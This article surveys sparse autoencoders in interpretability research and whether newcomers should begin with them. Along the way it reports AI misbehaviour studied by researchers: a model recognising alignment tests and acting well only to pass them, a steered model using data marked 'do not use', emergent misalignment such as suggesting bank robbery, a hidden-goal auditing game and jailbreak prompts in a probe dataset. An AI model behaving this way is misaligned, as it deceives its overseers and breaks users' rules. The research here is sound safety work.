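# Should newcomers to interpretability still start with sparse autoencoder projects?

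## What sparse autoencoders are and why beginners took them up

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained AI model, and many people enter the field through a first project lasting a few weeks. In 2023 and 2024, a common subject for these projects was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can read. Whether it is still a sensible choice has been disputed since March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

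### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, the list has 768 entries. These numbers contain whatever the model carries forward about the text, such as that the sentence is in French or that a name in it belongs to a politician.

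In some layers, each entry in the list is the output of a single neuron. Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, so a researcher can't interpret the list just by labelling each entry. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Concepts stored along these directions interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts are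 present at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training tiny networks to represent five features, of varying importance, in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but SAEs are built on the assumption that much of it does.

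### The method step by step

An SAE is a second, much simpler network for undoing superposition. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, save the activations from one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary.

The encoder comes first. It takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and turns it into a much longer list f of m numbers:

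f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the m numbers belongs to one latent, which is one entry in the dictionary, and gives the strength with which that latent is active. After training, nearly all of them are zero for any given activation. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its strength:

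x̂ = Df + c

The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions, one for each latent; c is another learned list of offsets; and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over the saved activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, and λ is a number the researcher sets to weight the penalty against the error. In the early papers, S(f) is the sum of the latents' strengths. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, instead count the active latents and give each latent a learned threshold below which its strength becomes zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that an SAE could reproduce its input without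 separating anything if there were no penalty, but that too large a penalty makes the reconstruction worse.

This is still the standard recipe. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give a loss of the same form in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They also point out that the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but doesn't directly reward recovering the concepts the model uses. Lieberum and colleagues chose the neutral word "latent" for this reason, to distinguish the dictionary entries from the concepts they may or may not match.

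Checking the match takes extra work, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) automated in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had a language model describe each latent from passages where it was active, then use the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Of the first five latents in one dictionary, the one described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description didn't help predict the latent's activity. In the early layers, the latents scored well above single neurons and older ways of splitting up activations on average, but by the final layer this advantage had almost disappeared.

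### Probes

A linear probe instead starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects examples, labels each one yes or no, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The standard choice is logistic regression, which learns one weight for each entry of its input, adds up the weighted entries, and converts the total into a probability. A probe that uses the whole activation is called "dense".

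Most of the skill in probing goes into the labels. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the examples are all names of people, some of them politicians, the probe may pick up anything political, including the phrase "The Democratic Party". If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may only detect people.

A k-sparse probe is a classifier that may use only k inputs. Gurnee and colleagues used neurons as the inputs, while SAE researchers use latents. To build a probe, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, run every labelled example through the SAE's encoder and compute each latent's average strength on the "yes" examples and on the "no" examples. They keep the k latents with the widest gap between the two averages and fit a logistic regression to only those.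 A person can inspect every input to the classifier when k = 16, but it performs better when k = 128. To compare probes, they use AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

A dense probe takes very little compute to train, but it needs labels, and therefore a concept that somebody has already thought of. An SAE needs no labels and may turn up concepts that nobody was looking for, but it takes much more compute to train. For the Gemma Scope collection of SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. A k-sparse probe on latents needs both labels and an SAE.

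### A small example of lost information

Suppose an activation has only two entries, x = (3, 1), and an SAE's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The offsets are zero, the penalty is λ times the number of active latents, and λ is 2. Using both latents rebuilds the activation exactly, for a loss of 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. Using only (1, 0) gives the reconstruction (3, 0), with an error of 1 and a penalty of 2, for a loss of 3. This loss is lower, so the SAE keeps only the direction (1, 0).

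A linear probe that reads the second coordinate gets 1 from the activation and 0 from the reconstruction. If that coordinate carried the concept the researcher cared about, the reconstruction has lost the concept, and a k-sparse probe has no active latent from which to recover it.

The reconstruction would still score well, because the SAE has kept 9 of the activation's squared length of 10, or 90 per cent. Figures for real SAEs are similar. Bloom (2024) reported in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that his SAEs explained 99 per cent of the variance in the activations at the first layer and between 91 and 94 per cent in the last six. A high percentage does not show which directions make up the missing part.

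The missing part, here (0, 1), is the reconstruction error, which careful researchers track. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that anyone who edits a latent and then feeds the bare reconstruction back into the model has both made the edit and dropped the error. Adding the error back leaves only the edit. They also warn against treating an inactive latent as proof that the information is absent, since the SAE may have spread a concept over several latents, or a more specialised latent may have taken over part of it. The two-number case proves only that information can go missing, and it would take experiments to find out how often that happens to concepts people want to detect.

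### The rise of SAEs in 2023 and 2024

The two founding papers appeared within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on two small open models from the Pythia family. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They studied one SAE with 4,096 latents in detail and argued that its typical latent was interpretable.

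Researchers soon applied SAEs to larger models. On 6 June 2024, OpenAI announced that it had broken GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, a few weeks after Anthropic had announced millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet (Willison 2024, *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*). Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said its two main goals that year were to scale SAEs up and do basic science on them. Neel Nanda, who was on that team, called SAEs a big focus of recent work in *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. He also mentored a great many newcomers, and Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's popularity to him in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*.

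SAEs were practical for beginners because they could download ones that others had already trained. In early 2024, Bloom released twelve free SAEs for GPT-2 Small, each with about 25,000 latents. A student could even afford to train one from scratch at that scale. Bloom reported that an earlier SAE cost about ten dollars and took 20 hours on one graphics processor, and a later, smaller one took three hours. That August, Gemma Scope provided more than 400 free SAEs, with over 30 million latents, for Google's far more capable Gemma 2 models. More SAEs have been released since. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

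Beginners could explore SAEs without writing code by using Neuronpedia, a free website. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons and turned to supporting researchers in early 2024. Lin and Bloom (2024) presented it as a browser for SAEs in *Announcing Neuronpedia*. Each latent had a page showing the passages that activated it most. Because these passages can mislead, visitors could also enter a new sentence to see whether it activated the latent. Neuronpedia still offers its tools without set-up or a graphics processor, though SAEs are now one entry on a list of nine.

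Beginners also had many projects to choose from. Bloom suggested finding latents that tend to be active together, duplicates between neighbouring layers, and latents whose Neuronpedia-style summary pages are misleading. Lieberum and colleagues listed about two dozen open problems, some small enough to finish in a few weeks. Several reflected doubts about SAEs, including whether they find a model's "true" concepts, how much they miss, and how well they do on real-world tasks in a fair comparison with simpler methods. A newcomer in 2024 could therefore start using an SAE in an afternoon, although nobody had established that it was the best tool for the job.

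### How a mentored project works at MATS

Many of these first projects took place at MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. By 2026 MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and more than 100 mentors. Candidates apply first to a broad track and then to particular streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme page, fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, and can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get unstuck. For the autumn 2026 round, MATS offered a monthly stipend of $5,000 and a monthly computing budget of $8,000.

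The fellow and mentor typically agree on the project's scope in the early weeks. A written research plan is due about halfway through, and the fellow presents the results at a symposium at the end. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The timetable suits subjects where the tools already exist, because a fellow who spends the first month building infrastructure has little time left for research.

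SAEs fitted that timetable well. Cunningham listed MATS as an affiliation on the 2023 paper, and Bloom produced his GPT-2 Small release there under Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Two other fellows, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, worked on the lack of good measures of SAE quality. In a paper with Nanda and other colleagues, they adapted a task in which a person switches off irrelevant latents to remove misleading cues from a classifier. They replaced the person with a language model so that the task could score SAEs automatically. In *MATS Applications*, his guide for people applying to work with him, Nanda recalls that he was mainly interested in SAE projects in earlier rounds.

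## The case against starting with sparse autoencoders

The main argument against SAEs is that if they were a large advance, it should be easy to find tasks where they beat simple methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this argument in a March 2025 post, after much of the field had worked on SAEs for well over a year. They knew of a few fair comparisons that SAEs had won, such as one on stopping a model from writing regular expressions, but they thought most of these were niche or contrived. A beginner who has ten or twelve weeks for a first project and spends them on SAEs has less time for methods with a better record.

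Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare an SAE's latents with. So the DeepMind team looked for a downstream task, one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if SAEs were ever going to help with a problem as hard as catching a deceptive model.

### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to decide whether a user's prompt asks for help with something harmful. The training data included harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of test prompts, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks asked the model to play a role. A harmful prompt was labeled harmful even if the jailbreak worked. The team also put alarming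 text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text.

There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test had another 3,850 examples, which came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless tasks that didn't appear in training.

Smith and colleagues thought a probe limited to a few SAE latents might do no better than a dense probe on familiar prompts but would do better on the unfamiliar prompts in the out-of-distribution test. A dense probe may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, and a probe that uses only a few latents, each ideally standing for one concept, should be less able to do so.

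The experiment used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The metric was AUROC, also called AUC, on which a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD test.

Probes on single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Probes on several latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution test, the opposite of the prediction. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that a probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set, but in their results section they say that five or more largely close the gap to the dense probe. They may have used different standards of fit. In both places they report that a gap remained.

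The SAEs, which came from Gemma Scope, may have performed poorly because they had been trained on ordinary text but no real conversations. Finetuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap, and training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well.

The team also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. AUROC was only 0.0018 lower than for a probe on the original activations on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on the OOD test. With a finetuned SAE, the OOD drop was 0.039. The reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent, much as the two-number example lost its second coordinate.

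Smith and colleagues deprioritised fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, "for the moment". They kept SAEs as one of their tools and said they didn't think SAEs were useless, but speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They found the probing results disheartening but wouldn't have changed direction because of them alone. Other groups had reported similar failures in probing, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), and SAEs had a growing list of known flaws.

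### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the widest test of SAE probes as a MATS project. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this paper and the DeepMind post, so the two results don't come from fully separate groups. The paper's test is much broader than the post's, with 113 yes-or-no datasets on questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another.

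The experiment imitates someone who needs a classifier and doesn't care how it works. The researchers tried five ordinary methods, picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its score on a separate test set. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes are useful, the test score should rise. Because the choice depends only on validation data, nobody can make SAEs look good by picking the winner after seeing the test results.

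With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in hard conditions, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, made one class as rare as 5 per cent. Neither change gave SAEs a meaningful average advantage. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels were then no longer reliable, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again SAEs had no meaningful average advantage.

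The researchers also tested eight datasets with out-of-distribution versions, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one case, the cause was a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99 but wasn't active on the French phrase at all. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why an earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. When the SAE probe and the baselines all used only the last token of a prompt, the SAE probe won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, its win rate rose to 19.6 per cent when it could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while the baselines still used one token. Once the baselines included a method that could also use the whole prompt, the SAE win rate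 fell to 8.7 per cent. A beginner who stopped before adding that method would have reported a success that came largely from a weak baseline.

SAEs do better in some cases. In a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, a single SAE latent identified the mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later post by the same team, mentions a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though they still lost on English-only data. Kantamneni and colleagues present their work as one careful data point, not a case against SAEs in general. They also say more work on SAE probes might change the result, provided the baselines get the same effort.

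### Steering

Steering means changing what a model writes by editing its activations as it runs. With an SAE, the researcher chooses a latent and adds its direction to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler methods at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it.

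In the steering test, the model responded to ordinary instructions while each method pushed it to include a particular concept. A language model gave every answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concept in text.

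| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest steering methods, beat SAEs at both detection and steering. It subtracts the average activation on text without a concept from the average on text with it. SAEs did steer better than linear probes, so the direction that best detects a concept isn't necessarily a good one for producing it. Using labelled examples to choose latents greatly improved SAEs' detection, but only to the level of a classifier that counts words. Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of latents, which tend to be about individual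 tokens and miss broader ideas.

Two later papers defend SAEs by choosing the latents more carefully. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that some latents respond strongly to a pattern in the input and others strongly affect what the model writes, but few do both. To find the latents that affect the output, they strengthened each one while the model continued a neutral phrase, and checked whether the words associated with that latent became more likely.

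With only the latents that did best on this check, SAE steering scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of the 9B model, up from 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. The new scores are near the 0.602 and 0.580 that AxBench reports for LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, but only about half of what prompting achieved. Not all of the gain came from choosing better latents, since Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 before they filtered out any. The higher averages also leave out every latent that failed the check. They are good evidence that some latents steer well, but there may be no such latent for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

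In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead relabelled the latents by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. For several of the forums, steering with the relabelled latents worked about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Their method needs labelled data, so it loses one of the SAE's main advantages over difference in means. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products. The replies show that AxBench understated what SAEs can do, but they don't give a beginner a reason to try an SAE before a prompt.

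Prompting isn't always an option. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

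The researchers tried both SAE latents and vectors made from contrasting prompts. Tim Hua, who worked on a similar project at MATS, gives an example of two prompts that differ only in whether they call a scenario fictional or real. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's gives a steering vector. Google DeepMind reports that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best. The team says that when it was still working on SAEs, it would have predicted that they would have an advantage on such an abstract concept.

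SAE latents did have an effect in one experiment in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which suppressed a latent for "fake or suspicious content". In one test scenario, the model had refused to train on user data marked "do not use", but with the latent suppressed it trained on the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. None of the interventions made bad behaviour more common than in two earlier Claude models. A steering vector may also add some misalignment of its own, besides removing the model's awareness of the test. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened here but considers it important to check.

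### Random baselines

In many SAE projects, researchers train a new variant and show that it scores better on standard measures. Google DeepMind spent a year doing this and now regards it as a tactical mistake. The team had reduced reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't say what that meant for anything it wanted to do with SAEs.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures show that an SAE has found real concepts. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity, then counted how many of the directions it recovered.

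When some directions were much more common than others, as they are in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 43 per cent. In an easier version where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions, though the 9 per cent figure doesn't apply to SAEs in general.

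In real language models, where nobody knows the right directions, the same researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

These restricted SAEs were only partly random, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the researchers froze the directions entirely, the differences were larger, with one type of SAE explaining 58 per cent of the variance instead of 85. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves. But the findings are still a serious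 problem for a newcomer who wants to build a better SAE, because an improvement of a few points on these measures may be little evidence that the SAE has learned anything real.

### What the probing result tests

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used SAEs in his own work, was glad that the DeepMind team had run its experiment but disagreed about what it showed. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly and completely into concepts people understand, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. He thought the experiment tested a claim that isn't specific to SAEs, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and he hadn't found the arguments for it very strong.

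Suppose what people label harmful intent is a blend of forty concepts, each contributing a little. A perfect SAE would have a latent for each concept, but a probe limited to 20 latents would miss half of them, while a dense probe could use them all. Smith and colleagues mention a similar possibility, and say they have become much less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a dense probe on out-of-distribution data.

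Marks's objection is weaker against the probes on reconstructions, because those probes were dense and didn't depend on a few latents being enough. A perfect SAE would rebuild the activation exactly, so a probe on its reconstruction would do as well as a probe on the original. The drop of 0.048 is therefore direct evidence that these SAEs were incomplete in a way that mattered for the task.

Marks also argued that someone who uses a dense probe only to classify prompts, and never studies the direction it has learned, isn't really doing interpretability. If such a probe is enough to solve the task, he said, people should lower their estimate of how much interpretability is needed, not only their estimate of SAEs. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, and that SAEs were still underperforming relative to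 the investment in them. A beginner who accepts Marks's point has no more reason to choose an SAE project, and may have less reason to choose some other interpretability projects too.

Nanda answered that the whole body of evidence had changed his mind, and that his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. He still thought it counted against SAEs. If they are justified by their practical use, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a result slightly below the dense probe's, but the clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model or because the SAEs were poor.

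Rajamanoharan largely accepted Marks's broader point and compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. Such methods can give a quick first impression of what is in a model or a dataset, but they often divide things up in unhelpful ways. He wrote that once a researcher has a definite hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably do better. Marks agreed with this description and said he had always treated SAEs that way.

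The DeepMind experiment includes an example of that first, exploratory use. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the final comparison. The dense probe beat the SAEs with a score of 0.999 on the OOD test, but it would presumably have learned the same false cues and done worse if the SAE work had not led the team to remove them.

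Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that an ordinary probe can reveal this kind of flaw. They ran a probe meant to recognise AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it responded most strongly, and found that it was reacting to punctuation. Smith and colleagues think the same approach would probably have worked on their data, but they aren't sure they would have noticed the problem with only linear probes.

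## The case for continuing to work on sparse autoencoders

### Discovering unknown concepts

In most of the tests that SAEs lost, researchers chose a concept in advance, such as harmful intent, and compared how well different methods detected it or made a model write about it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts. It distinguishes tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as probing, steering and unlearning, from discovery, where the researcher wants a concept that answers a question, such as what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be something familiar, like surprise, but it counts as unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand.

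Peng and colleagues think it makes sense that SAEs do worse than probes and prompting when the concept is already known. Probes benefit from information that an SAE's reconstruction leaves out, and prompting is hard to outperform at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. But neither method can identify an unknown concept, whereas an SAE offers thousands of candidates that a researcher can rank by how well they answer the research question.

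One of their main examples is an earlier study of news headlines, led by Movva. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings (lists of numbers representing whole texts) and picked the latents that best predicted how much engagement a headline got. A language model then described each latent, and these descriptions became the hypotheses. More of them were statistically significant than of those produced by prompting a language model or by older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful. Anyone can test such a hypothesis without the SAE by labelling the headlines for the concept directly, so it matters less here than in a classifier if a latent misses some cases.

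In another example, Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme in advance. Further experiments confirmed this. A researcher using only probes would have found this only if they had thought to look for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

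Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept all this and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. For instance, a company that wants to catch its model lying already knows what it is looking for. SAEs also have to beat other methods of discovering unknown concepts, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compared SAEs with language models at finding differences between sets of texts. The researchers ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which SAE latents were active anywhere in it, and looked for the latents whose frequency differed most between the sets. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. On average, the SAE method found larger differences than the language-model methods, which cost two to eight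 times as much. In a separate test, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, but whether a language model found them depended on the order in which it read the texts.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues then tested an improved language-model method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). A language model described how two models' answers to each prompt differed, the researchers grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. In three comparisons, this did about as well on new prompts as an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' SAE method. Kempf and colleagues see uses for both methods, because the language-model method described broader patterns of behaviour while the SAE method picked out details such as particular tokens.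 For example, when a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language-model method reported tables, while the SAE method reported pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that finetuning had cut one model's average answer from about 496 tokens to 68.

Nanda worked on both papers, so they don't come from rival groups. SAEs may still take less compute for someone comparing many models, since the latents recorded for each text can be reused. But a beginner can't assume that an SAE will discover more than a language model with well-designed prompts.

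### Looking inside the model

Both of those methods use only the text a model writes. Finetuning had given one of Kempf and colleagues' test models a hidden tendency to assume that its user was female. Neither method found it, because the assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues think someone with access to the model's activations could plausibly have found it.

The best-known SAE discovery of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced this effect by finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code or incorrect advice. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

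To find out why, Wang and colleagues ran an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's activations before and after finetuning, using 44 test prompts. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. Ten of these made the original model misbehave when strengthened and made the finetuned models behave better when suppressed. The strongest was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others were related to sarcasm. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters during its original training, and that finetuning on bad advice strengthened the whole character, not just the tendency to give bad advice.

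The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the finetuning data was bad, while the standard test still showed 0 per cent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues report that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods that use activations. But they point out that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that triggered it, and could compare the same model before and after a short finetuning. Kempf and colleagues' language-model method also detected harmful advice in an emergently misaligned model. It used only the model's answers, though, so it couldn't have shown what had changed inside the model.

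The latents that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour. A follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), instead compared good and bad answers from a single model to the same prompts, and estimated how much each latent had contributed to each answer. This found more latents that could steer the behaviour. The strongest, which was associated with provocative language, was also the strongest for a seemingly separate problem, in which a model endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. A researcher who had trained one probe for each problem would have had less reason to suspect a common cause.

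A newcomer can try this kind of work without access to GPT-4o. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes latents in Llama and Qwen models that become more active with emergent misalignment. The project released its SAEs, and Neuronpedia hosts them.

SAEs have also had some success in auditing, where investigators look for a problem without being told what it is. Marks helped run an auditing game at Anthropic in which the problem was a hidden goal, and Smith and colleagues cited this kind of exploratory work as one of the more promising uses of SAEs. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline for the game. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and as with the probing result, he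 didn't see this mainly as evidence against SAEs. However, semantic search needs the training data, which an outside auditor might not have.

The question-mark latent that exposed a flaw in the DeepMind team's prompts is a more modest discovery, and the team could probably have found the flaw with a simpler method. Smith and colleagues do mention one practical advantage of using SAEs to inspect data. The SAE can come from a different model, so a researcher could use a small open model to check a dataset before training a larger one on it.

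### Removing a cue without labels

Marks thinks only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He puts more weight on cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. Suppose people reward a model for answers they believe are correct. The model might learn to say what it thinks is true, or what it thinks the people believe. If the two always agree in the training data, no labelled example distinguishes them, so nobody can train a probe on the difference.

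In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called SHIFT for such cases and tested it on a classifier that labels the subject of a short biography as a professor or a nurse. They deliberately trained the classifier on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, it got the profession right only 61.9 per cent of the time, while its predictions matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

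The researchers then identified the 67 latents that they estimated had the most influence on the classifier. They read passages that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession, and switched those off. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent, and the share of predictions that matched gender fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. Further training on the same biased data, with the 55 latents still off, raised accuracy on profession to 93.1 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent for a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers never used labels that separated gender from profession. They couldn't do the same with individual neurons, because almost none were interpretable.

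A much simpler method also works on this test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the remaining text. The probe reached 93.7 per cent, but only 86.5 per cent at the layer used in the original experiment. The post also repeats SHIFT with just ten latents from the start of the model, where activations represent individual tokens without their context. Switching off those ten gave 85.6 per cent, most of the benefit of switching off all 55. So on this test, SHIFT may have needed little more than latents that detect words like "she".

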